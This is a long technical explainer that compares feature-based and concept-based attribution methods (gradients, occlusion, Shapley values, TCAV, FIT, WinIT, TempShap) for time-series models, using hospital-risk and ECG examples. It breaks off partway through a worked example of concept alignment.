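# Concept-based and feature-based attribution for time-series models

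## What is the difference between a feature attribution and a concept attribution?

Attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring the things that may have contributed to it. A feature attribution scores the model's inputs. For a hospital model that estimates a patient's risk of kidney injury, it might give one score to the latest blood creatinine reading and another to the heart rate. A concept attribution scores a pattern or attribute that people can name, such as an infection, whether or not it is one of the model's inputs. People specify the concept by collecting examples of it. Researchers first developed several of the best-known methods of both kinds for image classifiers and later adapted them to time series, which are data recorded repeatedly over time, such as vital signs, heart and brain recordings, and bank transactions.

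When a patient in intensive care develops an infection, their temperature may climb, their heart rate may rise and a doctor may order antibiotics. The hospital record has a column for each of these but none for the infection itself. Varkila, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Early detection of ICU-acquired infections using high-frequency electronic health record data*, followed 4,444 patients and had to date each infection indirectly, by the start of antibiotics or by a blood culture that later turned positive. Fever, falling platelets and a rise in C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) were consistently strong predictors, but the importance of many signs changed during the stay. Fast breathing and low oxygen, for example, mattered more after the seventh day. No single sign can substitute for the missing infection column. Doctors once used temperature, heart rate, breathing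 rate and white-cell count to recognise sepsis, the life-threatening response to infection. According to *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis*, those signs appear in intensive care patients regardless of why they were admitted, and relying on them still misses some severe cases.

### From a table of measurements to a risk

A multivariate time series is a table with $T$ rows, one per time step, and $D$ columns, one per feature. The cell $x_{t,d}$ holds the value of feature $d$ at time $t$, such as the temperature at 3 p.m. These tables can be very large. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) splits hospital records into one-hour steps with 70,770 features each, most of them blank in any given hour, so one patient's day has nearly 1.7 million cells.

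Their model is a recurrent neural network, which processes the rows in order and carries a summary of the earlier ones forward. At time $t$, layer $l$ turns the rows up to that point into a vector, the activation $a_{t,l} = f_l(x_{1:t})$. The remaining layers, $h_l$, turn the activation into an output $F_t = h_l(a_{t,l})$ between 0 and 1, here the risk of acute kidney injury within 48 hours, which the model recomputes every hour. Feature attributions assign scores to the inputs in the table, while concept attributions work on the activations.

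### Scores for the inputs

*CoLaX* (2026) sorts the feature attributions now in use on time series into gradient, perturbation and Shapley methods.

The gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, and for a time series it reads

$$g_{t,d} = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the predicted risk would change if the temperature at time $t$ changed very slightly and everything else stayed the same. It can mislead because it measures the slope at only one point. The predicted risk flattens out as it nears 0 or 1, so a fever that has already driven the risk to 0.99 may have a gradient close to zero. Gradients can also mislead for drug orders, which are either present or absent and so cannot change by a tiny amount.

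Occlusion, a perturbation method, removes the input instead. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it for pictures: cover part of the image with a grey square and watch the classifier's output. In a table, the equivalent of the grey square is a baseline $b$, a neutral value that stands in for the real one:

$$o_{t,d} = F_t(x) - F_t(x \text{ with } x_{t,d} = b)$$

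Mincu and colleagues set $b$ to 0, which means the population average for their standardised measurements and "absent" for a yes-or-no entry such as a drug order.

Occlusion removes one input at a time, so when inputs interact, its scores may not add up to the total change in the model's output. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 when temperature and heart rate are both at baseline, 0.15 when only one is at its actual, raised value, and 0.40 when both are. Resetting either one to baseline lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.15, so each gets a score of 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.50, but the risk rose by only 0.30.

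The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids the double counting. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins, over all the groups the person could join. With inputs for employees and the model's output for profit, the share of input $i$ is

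$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ keep their real values and the rest take baseline values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an equivalent recipe that is easier to picture: put the inputs in a random order, switch them from baseline to real value one by one, note how much the output moves at each switch, and average over all orders. In the example, temperature adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes after heart rate, so it scores 0.15. Heart rate scores 0.15 too, and the sum is exactly the 0.30 to be explained.

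Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the number of groups doubles with every input. Most practical versions therefore estimate the values from a sample of groups. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the approach popular by presenting SHAP, a framework for Shapley-type scores. For sequences, *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of groups by switching off a feature for the whole sequence, or every feature at one time step. It scores individual cells only after merging most of the table into a few blocks.

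The choice of baseline can change a feature's attribution. Chen and colleagues describe a model that receives height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for each. A man's gender scores zero if the programmer codes male as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where male is coded as 1. For temperature, an average is a more sensible baseline than zero, although the average intensive-care patient is not healthy.

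Some Shapley methods fill in missing inputs with values that tend to occur alongside the ones present, instead of using a fixed baseline. The scores then partly describe the data rather than the model. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. Filling in values this way gave non-zero scores to the seven unused inputs as well, while using a fixed baseline gave them zero.

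Despite their differences, these methods return the same kind of object. An attribution map "shares the shape of the input" (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*). Given a $T$ by $D$ table of measurements, the method returns a $T$ by $D$ table of scores, or a summary of its rows or columns. For the infected patient, the high scores might fall on the temperature at two o'clock, the heart rate at three and the antibiotic order at four. A doctor may well conclude from these scores that the patient has an infection, but the table has no cell for an infection score.

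### Scores for a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a way to get such a score without changing the trained model.

The analyst begins by collecting examples of the concept and a control group without it. For infection, the examples could be stretches of hospital records that meet a rule. *Association of Postoperative Stress Hyperglycemia Ratio with Suspected Infection, Culture Positivity, Sepsis*, a study of 1,408 neurosurgery patients, counts an infection as suspected if intravenous antibiotics follow a diagnostic culture within 72 hours, or if the culture follows the antibiotics within 24 hours. This rule identifies suspected infections, which may not be confirmed. Because the examples determine what the concept means, a concept built with this rule means "suspected infection"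 even if the analyst labels it "infection".

Next the analyst runs both groups through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. Such a classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of activations:

$$v_C \cdot a + b_C > 0 \text{ for concept examples}, \qquad v_C \cdot a + b_C \le 0 \text{ for controls}$$

Here $b_C$ is the classifier's offset and is unrelated to the baseline $b$. The vector $v_C$, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector (CAV). It is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the concept's side. Each layer has its own CAV, computed from that layer's activations. The separation is rarely perfect, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy at 80 to 95 per cent. With time series, the analyst must also choose which hours of activations to use,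 and Mincu and colleagues tried several time windows.

If the classifier does well on examples it was not trained on, the layer encodes the concept: someone could recover "infection" from the activations. That does not yet mean the risk depends on it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat these as two questions, one about whether the network encodes a concept and one about whether it uses the concept for its prediction. The accuracy of the classifier answers the question about encoding. For use, Kim and colleagues defined the conceptual sensitivity

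$$S_C(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_l(a + \epsilon v_C) - h_l(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_l(a) \cdot v_C$$

Conceptual sensitivity measures how fast the output rises or falls as the activations move slightly towards "infection". Like gradient attribution, it is a derivative of the model's output. Gradient attribution has one derivative for every cell of the input table, while conceptual sensitivity is a single derivative, taken at a later layer in a direction that a person chose. That direction need not match an input column, so an analyst can build a CAV even for an attribute the model never received, such as the patient's sex.

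The TCAV score sums up the sensitivities over a set of inputs $X_k$, usually all those of one class:

$$\text{TCAV}_C = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_C(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If a nudge towards infection raises the predicted risk for 90 of 100 patients who later developed kidney injury, the score is 0.9. Schnoor and colleagues read values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0 as a mostly negative one and near 0.5 as neutral. The score depends only on whether each patient's risk rises, not on how much it changes, so it is a poor measure of how much a concept matters.

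Any two sets of examples yield a CAV, even two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore retrained each CAV, typically 500 times, with a different random set for each run, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5.

### The original experiments on images

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, using concepts that were not among the networks' class labels. Many results were as expected, with red mattering for fire engines and stripes for zebras. The significance test rejected a spurious high score for dots in zebras. Some results were more troubling, such as the strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". Small sets of example images could be enough. With 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, the method ranked "arms" as the most important of the tested concepts for dumbbells, which agrees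 with earlier work in which a network's generated image of a dumbbell included an arm.

Agreement with common sense is weak evidence, since a network may well classify zebras by something other than stripes. A further experiment provided a better check. The researchers wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on captions with a different share of wrong words. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. If a network remained accurate, it must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cabs, the picture scored higher than the caption in every network. For cucumbers, both the picture's score and the accuracy rose as the captions became less reliable.

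The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn over the image, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. People were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This counts against reading saliency maps by eye, but it doesn't show that TCAV is easier to interpret, because the team didn't show the same people TCAV scores.

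### One patient or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one prediction, which for a time series usually means one patient at one moment. It might explain why a woman's estimated risk jumped at three in the afternoon. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, such as whether signs of infection tend to raise its risk estimates. A doctor at the bedside needs a local explanation. Wagner and colleagues argue that single local attributions are not enough for an auditor deciding whether a hospital should use the model, because an audit concerns behaviour across whole groups of patients. According to *L2GTX* (2026), most explanation research on time-series classifiers is still local.

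Both feature attributions and concept attributions can be local or global, although Kim and colleagues present TCAV as the global alternative to saliency maps. The TCAV score is global, but it is built from conceptual sensitivity, which is local and has a value for each patient at each hour. Gradients and occlusion scores are also local, and Mincu and colleagues averaged them over patients and time steps to rank features for the whole model.

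Both kinds of attribution lose information when they are aggregated over patients. A drug that strongly affects the predictions for a few patients can rank low in an average over thousands. A TCAV score of 0.5 for infection may mean that infection has no consistent effect on the predicted risk, or that it raises the predicted risk for half of the patients and lowers it for the other half.

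## Why do scores for single inputs fail to express a trend or a pattern across several inputs?

A trend is a relation between readings. A single temperature of 38.2 °C is neither rising nor falling, so a method that scores each reading separately has to divide the effect of a rise among the individual readings.

### A model that computes a slope

Suppose a model receives five hourly readings and outputs the slope of the straight line that fits them best, by the usual least-squares rule. That slope is a weighted sum:

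$$F(x) = -0.2\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + 0\,x_3 + 0.1\,x_4 + 0.2\,x_5$$

For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the output is 1, a rise of one unit per hour. The exact attributions are easy to find because the model is linear. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova et al., 2026) notes that the Shapley value of an input to a linear model is its weight times its difference from the baseline, $w_t(x_t - b)$. Occlusion gives the same scores here because the effect of one reading does not depend on the others.

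| Reading | Weight | Score with baseline 0 | Score with baseline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both columns add up to the slope, because a series that stays at either baseline has a slope of zero. But the columns agree only on the middle reading. The first reading counts against the rise in one column and towards it in the other. Both baselines are reasonable, since 0 is a common default and 3 is the average of the five readings.

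A reader who didn't know what the model computes could not work out from either column that it responds to a rise. A second model adds up the squared distances of the readings from 3 and divides by ten, which measures how widely the readings are spread. If the readings fell from 5 to 1, this model would output 1, while the slope model would output −1. But for the readings 1 to 5, both models output 1, and with a baseline of 3 both have the scores 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. A doctor who saw only that output and those scores could not tell whether the model had reacted to a rising temperature or to an unstable one.

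Gradients don't help much. The slope model's gradients are its weights, which stay the same whether the readings rise, fall or stay flat. At these readings, the spread model's gradients are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, double the slope model's, so the two maps have the same shape. Scoring the five readings as one block doesn't help either, because the block scores 1 in both models.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributions can at least show where a trend occurs. They generated series of 150 noisy values and placed one pattern, such as a steady rise, at a random position in each. Depending on the dataset, the rise was twice as long or twice as high in one class as in the other. Two types of neural network, ResNet and InceptionTime, distinguished the classes with 92 to 97 per cent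 accuracy.

The researchers then measured how well high attributions overlapped with the hidden rise, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the rises differed in length, occlusion and integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the real input) did no better than chance on ResNet. When they differed in height, the same two methods and the plain gradient scored between 0.22 and 0.59 on InceptionTime. A network might recognise a rise from its high end alone, so a poor score does not necessarily mean that the attribution is wrong. But even a perfect score would only mean that the method had marked the right stretch of time, and it could mark the same stretch for a wave or a sudden jump.

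The experiment also casts doubt on the removal test, which is the usual test for real data, where the correct attributions are unknown. Researchers delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Baer and colleagues found that attributions looked better for one class in seven of eight datasets when judged by the known positions, but better for the other class in six of eight when judged by removal. For individual series, the two measures were only weakly correlated.

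### When neighbouring readings carry the same information

A patient with a fever at two o'clock usually still has one at three. This correlation between time steps makes it harder to tell which reading affected the model's prediction. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that many attribution methods fail to distinguish direct influence from influence that passes through a later reading.

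The argument uses two small scenarios. In the first, the second reading follows the first with some random variation:

$$x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$$

Model A outputs $\beta x_2$ and ignores the first reading, $x_1$. Model B outputs $\beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$, so it uses both readings. The first reading helps predict model A's output, but only because it influences the second reading, $x_2$. The paper therefore requires a score of zero for $x_1$ in model A and a non-zero score in model B.

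Now take a method that looks at $x_1$ alone and measures how far, on average, knowing it shifts the expected output:

$$\Phi_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[F \mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[F]\,\bigr|$$

This is $|\beta\delta|\,m$ for model A and $|\beta\delta + \gamma|\,m$ for model B, where $m$ is the mean absolute deviation of $x_1$. With $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1$, both equal $0.5\,m$. The method then gives the first reading the same score in both models, even though only model B uses it.

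The second scenario removes the random variation, so $x_2 = \delta x_1$. Model C outputs $\beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$. The term in parentheses is zero for every series that can occur, so models A and C always give the same output on real data, and the paper requires them to have the same attributions. But the gradient for $x_1$ is zero in model A and $-\gamma\delta$ in model C. The gradient measures the effect of changing the first reading while the second stays the same, which never happens in this data. Replacing a reading with a baseline also creates impossible series.

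The paper also computes scores for $x_1$ in all three models. The methods include KernelSHAP (a common way of estimating SHAP scores), ShapTime and TS-MULE (two methods for time series), and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input).

| Method | Model A (should be 0) | Model B (should be above 0) | Model C (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
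| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

None of the methods gets all three right. The derivations for the single-reading score and the gradient prove that such failures can happen, but they don't show how often they happen in trained networks. The scores in the table come from three short formulas with two readings each.

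One of the paper's theorems is also too broad. It states that SHAP gives $x_1$ a non-zero score in model A however it fills in missing inputs, but the table correctly shows 0.00 for KernelSHAP. Model A never reads $x_1$, so switching $x_1$ from a fixed baseline to its real value doesn't change the model's output. The theorem does hold for versions of SHAP that fill in missing inputs with likely values instead of a fixed baseline, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes example.

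The requirement for model C is debatable too. If a faulty sensor corrupted only the first reading, model C's output would change and model A's would not, and a hospital might well want to know that. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a choice between explanations that are "true to the data" and explanations that are "true to the model". The paper's rule also requires a zero score for any input that adds nothing once the others are known. In the second scenario each reading determines the other, so both would have to score zero, even though the output depends on them.

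A steady rise creates the same difficulty, because two of its readings are enough to predict the rest. The way credit is divided among the readings then depends heavily on how the method fills in the ones it removes. The paper proposes replacing the single score with separate scores for each combination of source variable, target variable and time lag, but leaves open how to compute scores that meet its requirements.

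### Tests on heartbeats

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) let researchers check attributions on real recordings. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, usually from twelve angles, called leads. Each normal beat has a small P-wave, then the sharp QRS complex with its tall R-peak, then a rounded T-wave. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to output the height of one of these waves in each lead. If a network is trained to measure the P-wave, its attributions should be highest around the P-wave.

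They ran this check for three waves and two network designs, using a public collection of 21,799 ECGs. Three of the four attribution methods put the most weight on the R-peak even when the network was measuring the P-wave or the T-wave. These were integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer) and GradCAM (which builds its map from a layer's activations and was the most popular method in ECG research). According to the paper's text, only the plain gradient favoured the right wave in all six experiments. But a figure caption says that all the methods favoured the QRS complex, so the gradient's success is less certain than the other three methods' failures.

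The R-peak scores may not be entirely wrong. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a network could use the R-peak to locate a position within the beat before measuring another wave, in which case the R-peak does contribute to the output. But the map gives the R-peak and the measured wave the same kind of score, so a reader would probably conclude that the height of the R-peak mattered.

The experiment also supports the concern about correlated inputs. Attributions fell on the correct lead more often when it was a chest lead than when it was one of the six limb leads, four of which are calculated from the other two. They were most accurate for leads that had little in common with the rest.

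Several rules that cardiologists use involve more than one point on the ECG. One sign of left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, is a QRS complex at least 120 milliseconds wide. This width is the time between two points, but the networks' attributions for this diagnosis fell mostly on the R-peak in one lead. Wagner and colleagues found it hard to judge the importance of the width from such an attribution map, so they used a concept test instead. A rule for an enlarged left ventricle adds the height of the R-peak in one chest lead to the depth of the S-wave, the dip after the R-peak, in another. The maps highlighted R-peaks but showed little attribution at the S-wave, and they could not have shown whether the network added the two together.

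Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, evaluated 12 attribution methods with a dataset of 873,710 heartbeats, each a representative beat from a ten-second ECG. They used nearly all of the beats for training, and the test set contained 1,351 beats from 250 patients. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' average area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

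The attributions were much less consistent than the predictions. Maps from different families of methods had little in common. When the researchers applied one method to ten networks trained for the same diagnosis, the average correlation between the maps was 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods, with a low of 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and a high of 0.82 for SmoothGrad. These results make it risky to draw medical conclusions from a single map. They don't prove that the maps are wrong, because the methods measure different things and two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the heartbeat.

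Two further tests measure faithfulness more directly. In one, Arends and colleagues took a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. Once all the weights are random, the new attribution maps should not resemble the originals. The correlation between them fell to about zero for most methods, but some remained for the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. The other, a removal test, replaced the highest-scoring 30 per cent of each heartbeat. The AUC fell to about 0.50 with SmoothGrad's scores and 0.65 with the gradient's, but only to 0.92 with GradCAM's.

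GradCAM did badly in both ECG studies. The plain gradient passed Wagner and colleagues' check and did fairly well in the removal test, but its maps partly reflect something other than what the network learned.

Even a faithful map can be ambiguous. Arends and colleagues point out that a highlighted T-wave could mean that its height, its shape, or the QT interval mattered. The QT interval is the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T-wave. The interpretation of some signs also depends on the rest of the ECG. A raised ST segment, the section between the QRS complex and the T-wave, can appear in two of the chest leads of a healthy person, but it suggests a poor blood supply to the heart when certain changes appear elsewhere in the ECG. The researchers rate explanations on a scale from 0 for a bare prediction to 5 for an expert's account, and they place attribution maps at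 level 1 because the maps only show a location.

### Methods that take time into account

Most of the methods above treat the table of measurements as a collection of separate cells. Others take the order of the readings into account. FIT, which Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What went wrong and when?*, starts from the change in a prediction between one time step and the next. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probabilities given everything up to time $t$, $p_{t-1}$ the prediction without the newest readings, and $p_{t-1,S}$ the prediction when only the new readings of the features in $S$ are added. The score is

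$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S})$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term is the size of the change and the second is the part that $S$ leaves unexplained. If a patient's risk jumps at three o'clock and the new temperature alone accounts for it, the second term is zero and temperature gets the full score. For the readings it hides, FIT uses a second model to generate plausible values from the patient's history.

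The set $S$ can contain several features, so FIT can score heart rate and blood pressure together. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider this important because independent changes in the two can be a warning sign. The joint score measures how much the pair contributed, but not whether it contributed because the two changed independently.

FIT measures only effects at the time step when a reading arrives. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) showed this limit in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, using artificial data in which the correct label switches from 0 to 1 when a spike appears in one of three series. On a scale where 1 is perfect, FIT scored 0.80 at finding the spike. When the label switched two steps after the spike, FIT's score dropped to 0.002.

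Their own method, WinIT, scored 1.00 and 0.996 in the same two tests. To measure how a reading at time $a$ affects the prediction at a later time $b$, it removes the feature from $a$ to $b$, then only from $a+1$ to $b$, and subtracts the second effect from the first:

$$I(S,a,b) = i(S)_a^b - i(S)_{a+1}^b$$

Removing only the reading at $a$ could hide its influence, because later readings often carry much of the same information. WinIT detects delayed effects by averaging the result over a window of later predictions.

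Dynamask learns a mask, with values close to 0 or 1, that keeps or hides each cell of the table, and it replaces hidden cells with a smoothed version of the series. It also ranked the delayed spike at or near the top. Leung and colleagues compared all three methods on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model's AUC was 0.81, and removing each patient's 50 highest-scored readings lowered it by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask and 0.073 for FIT. This is another removal test, and the researchers found that the way they removed readings could change how other methods compared.

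FIT, WinIT and Dynamask avoid some of the errors in the two-reading scenarios. In *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, all three correctly give the first reading, $x_1$, a score of 0.00 in models A and C. But in model B, which does use $x_1$, FIT and WinIT also give it 0.00, and Dynamask gives it only 0.01. The paper counts that 0.01 as a success, although it counts TS-MULE's 0.01 for model A as a failure.

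TempShap, by Zhao and colleagues, explains models that forecast several steps ahead. It computes a Shapley value for every input cell and every forecast step. It divides the forecast's accuracy (the negative squared error) among the cells, so a cell scores positively if including it brings the forecast closer to the actual outcome. Averaging the sizes of the scores in different ways shows when in the past a feature acts and how its influence changes over the forecast. In a test with two planted signals centred on input steps 9.5 and 17.5, TempShap placed them at 9.7 and 17.0.

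TempShap also handles duplicated information better than removing one cell at a time. When two inputs were noisy copies of the same signal, one-at-a-time removal gave the pair only about half the credit it deserved, because the remaining copy made up for the missing one. TempShap gave the pair about the right amount. Its advantage in removal tests depended on how the researchers replaced deleted cells. Its ranking beat the one-at-a-time method in 26 of 27 runs when they used averages, but in only 11 of 27 when they used values that were plausible given the remaining cells. The standard version also needs the true outcome, so it can explain a forecast's error afterwards but not an alarm when it goes off.

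Time-aware methods can therefore find delayed effects and handle correlated readings better, but they still score individual inputs or groups of inputs. If the true value in the slope example is also 1, TempShap with a baseline of 3 gives the five readings scores of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the same scores it gives for the spread model. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that FIT would need a different generator to handle gradual trends. Leung and colleagues want future methods to identify patterns or trends over a series of readings instead of scoring each one. Such a method has to score the trend itself, either as a component of the signal with its own Shapley value or as a concept that people define with examples of rising series.

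## How is a concept that unfolds over time found and tested inside a model?

An infection develops over hours or days, so an analyst building an infection concept needs stretches of patients' records. The analyst has to decide where each stretch begins and ends and which of its hours represent the concept. Mincu and colleagues adapted TCAV to this problem for recurrent networks. They test separately whether a layer encodes the concept, whether the concept is present in a given patient at a given hour, and whether it influences the predicted risk.

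### Choosing the hours and the patients

The analyst first writes a rule that finds the concept in the records and marks a time window, from $t_{start}$ to $t_{end}$. To check the method, Mincu and colleagues began with kidney injury itself, which their hospital model predicts. They looked for patients whose kidneys worked normally at first and deteriorated later in the stay. The window ended at the hour when the injury reached the second of three stages of severity, and in one version it started 24 hours earlier. The controls were patients with no recorded kidney injury, and their windows ended at a random hour of their stay.

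The control group matters as much as the examples, because the CAV captures whatever separates the two. For another concept, the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys. Everyone in both groups developed kidney injury, but only the concept group had received one of these drugs beforehand. With healthy controls, the classifier could have separated the groups by kidney injury alone, and the CAV might have had little to do with painkillers. Kim and colleagues call this kind of direction a relative CAV and use it to distinguish closely related concepts, such as brown and black hair.

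The groups can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the concept. If infected patients tend to stay longer in hospital, a classifier might separate them from the controls by length of stay. Mincu and colleagues therefore matched the groups on age, gender, length of stay, time from admission to the kidney injury (or to the end of the window) and death in hospital. They put these characteristics on a common scale by standardising them, and they measured the distance between patients $p$ and $q$ as the sum of the absolute differences:

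$$d(p,q) = \sum_j |z_{p,j} - z_{q,j}|$$

An assignment algorithm then picked the controls that minimized the total distance. Matching only accounts for the listed characteristics, and the researchers warn that a confounder they missed could still produce a convincing CAV.

### Three ways to train the classifier

A recurrent network produces a new activation vector for every hour, so the analyst must also choose which vectors to give the linear classifier. Mincu and colleagues compared three strategies.

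The end-point strategy uses only the activations at $t_{end}$. It assumes that these activations can represent the whole trajectory, which is plausible for a recurrent network because its activations summarize the earlier hours.

The window strategy treats the activations at each of many steps between $t_{start}$ and $t_{end}$ as a separate example, which gives the classifier more to learn from. The hospital version took ten steps from each patient, which keeps long stays from outweighing short ones. Ten hours from one patient resemble each other, though, so they carry less information than one hour from each of ten patients.

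The difference strategy assumes that the concept is a change, so it subtracts the activations at $t_{start}$ from those at $t_{end}$. Suppose two patients both end at the activations (1, 1), but one started at (1, 0) and the other was at (1, 1) all along. An end-point classifier receives the same vector for both. A difference classifier receives (0, 1) for the first patient and (0, 0) for the second, which distinguishes a rise from a steady high level. The difference is also noisier, because both activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. If those variations are independent, the difference has twice the variance of either activation.

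The researchers also ran each trained classifier on the hours outside its window, to see whether the concept looks the same at other times. On hospital records, the end-point classifier for kidney injury recognised only about 30 per cent of the hours in the concept group, which suggests the concept may look different at other times. But the test was harsh because it counted every hour of those patients' stays as kidney injury, including the days when their kidneys were healthy.

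### Testing the classifier against chance

The hospital model has 200 units in each recurrent layer, and its end-point CAV for kidney injury came from 161 examples. In 200 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate 161 points under almost any labelling, even a random one, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the classifier has learned anything. Only accuracy on held-out examples is informative, and with so few examples it can be high by chance.

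To check whether a classifier's accuracy could be due to chance, Mincu and colleagues draw 100 bootstrap resamples, which are random selections from the examples with repeats allowed. They train a classifier on each resample and test it on held-out data, which shows how much the accuracy varies with the choice of examples. For each resample, they also shuffle the labels "concept" and "control" ten times and train a classifier on each shuffled version. These 1,000 classifiers show what accuracy to expect when the labels are random.

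They compare the real and shuffled classifiers on AUC and on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy in the two groups so that 50 per cent is chance. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) describe the criterion more fully in *Best of both worlds*, a follow-up by largely the same team. They call the CAV significant if the proportion of shuffled classifiers that do at least as well as the real one is below 0.05, or fewer than 50 out of 1,000. An analyst who tests several concepts or layers needs a stricter limit, since one test in twenty will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Testing two concepts in three layers takes six tests, so for each real classifier, no more than eight of the 1,000 shuffled ones may match or beat it.

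Kim and colleagues proposed a test of whether the concept influences the model's output, which compares TCAV scores with 0.5. According to Schrouff and colleagues, the published code for this test instead compares the scores with those of random CAVs. The shuffled classifiers can also provide this comparison, since each yields a direction. If the real CAV affects the output no more than the shuffled ones do, there is no evidence that the concept influences the output.

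Passing the permutation test means that the two groups' activations differ, but the concept may not be the reason. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to any confounding factor as well as to the concept. A classifier that recognises infected patients by their length of stay would therefore pass just as easily as one that recognises infection, so the groups have to be matched on such factors first.

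A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the layer may hold the information in a form that a flat boundary cannot pick out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, describes classifiers with hidden layers of their own that can find such non-linear patterns. But *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cites the concern that a more complex classifier may infer features that the network itself never uses.

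### Presence and influence

Once there is a significant CAV, the analyst can measure whether a patient's activations point along it. Kim and colleagues had used this idea to sort photographs. When they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Mincu and colleagues compute the similarity at every time step and obtain the concept alignment:

$$\text{tCA}_C(t) = \frac{a_t \cdot v_C}{\lVert a_t \rVert}$$

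Because the CAV has length one, the result lies between −1 and 1. To find out whether the concept is growing, they replace the activations with their change over a fixed lag $dt$, such as 24 hours:

$$\text{tCA}_C(t) = \frac{(a_t - a_{t-dt}) \cdot v_C}{\lVert a_t - a_{t-dt} \rVert}$$

They use this second version throughout their experiments. To measure influence, they compute the conceptual sensitivity (CS) of the original TCAV at every step, $\text{CS}_C(t) = \nabla h_l(a_t) \cdot v_C$. They describe CS as a cosine similarity, but the formula does not divide by the length of the gradient, so CS has no fixed range and depends on how steeply the output responds as well as on the gradient's direction.

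A layer with only two units is enough to show how the measures differ. Suppose the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the patient's activations have moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1) over the past day, and the gradient of the risk is now (0.1, −0.05). The change in activations is (0, 1), which has length one, so

$$\text{tCA} = 0 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$$

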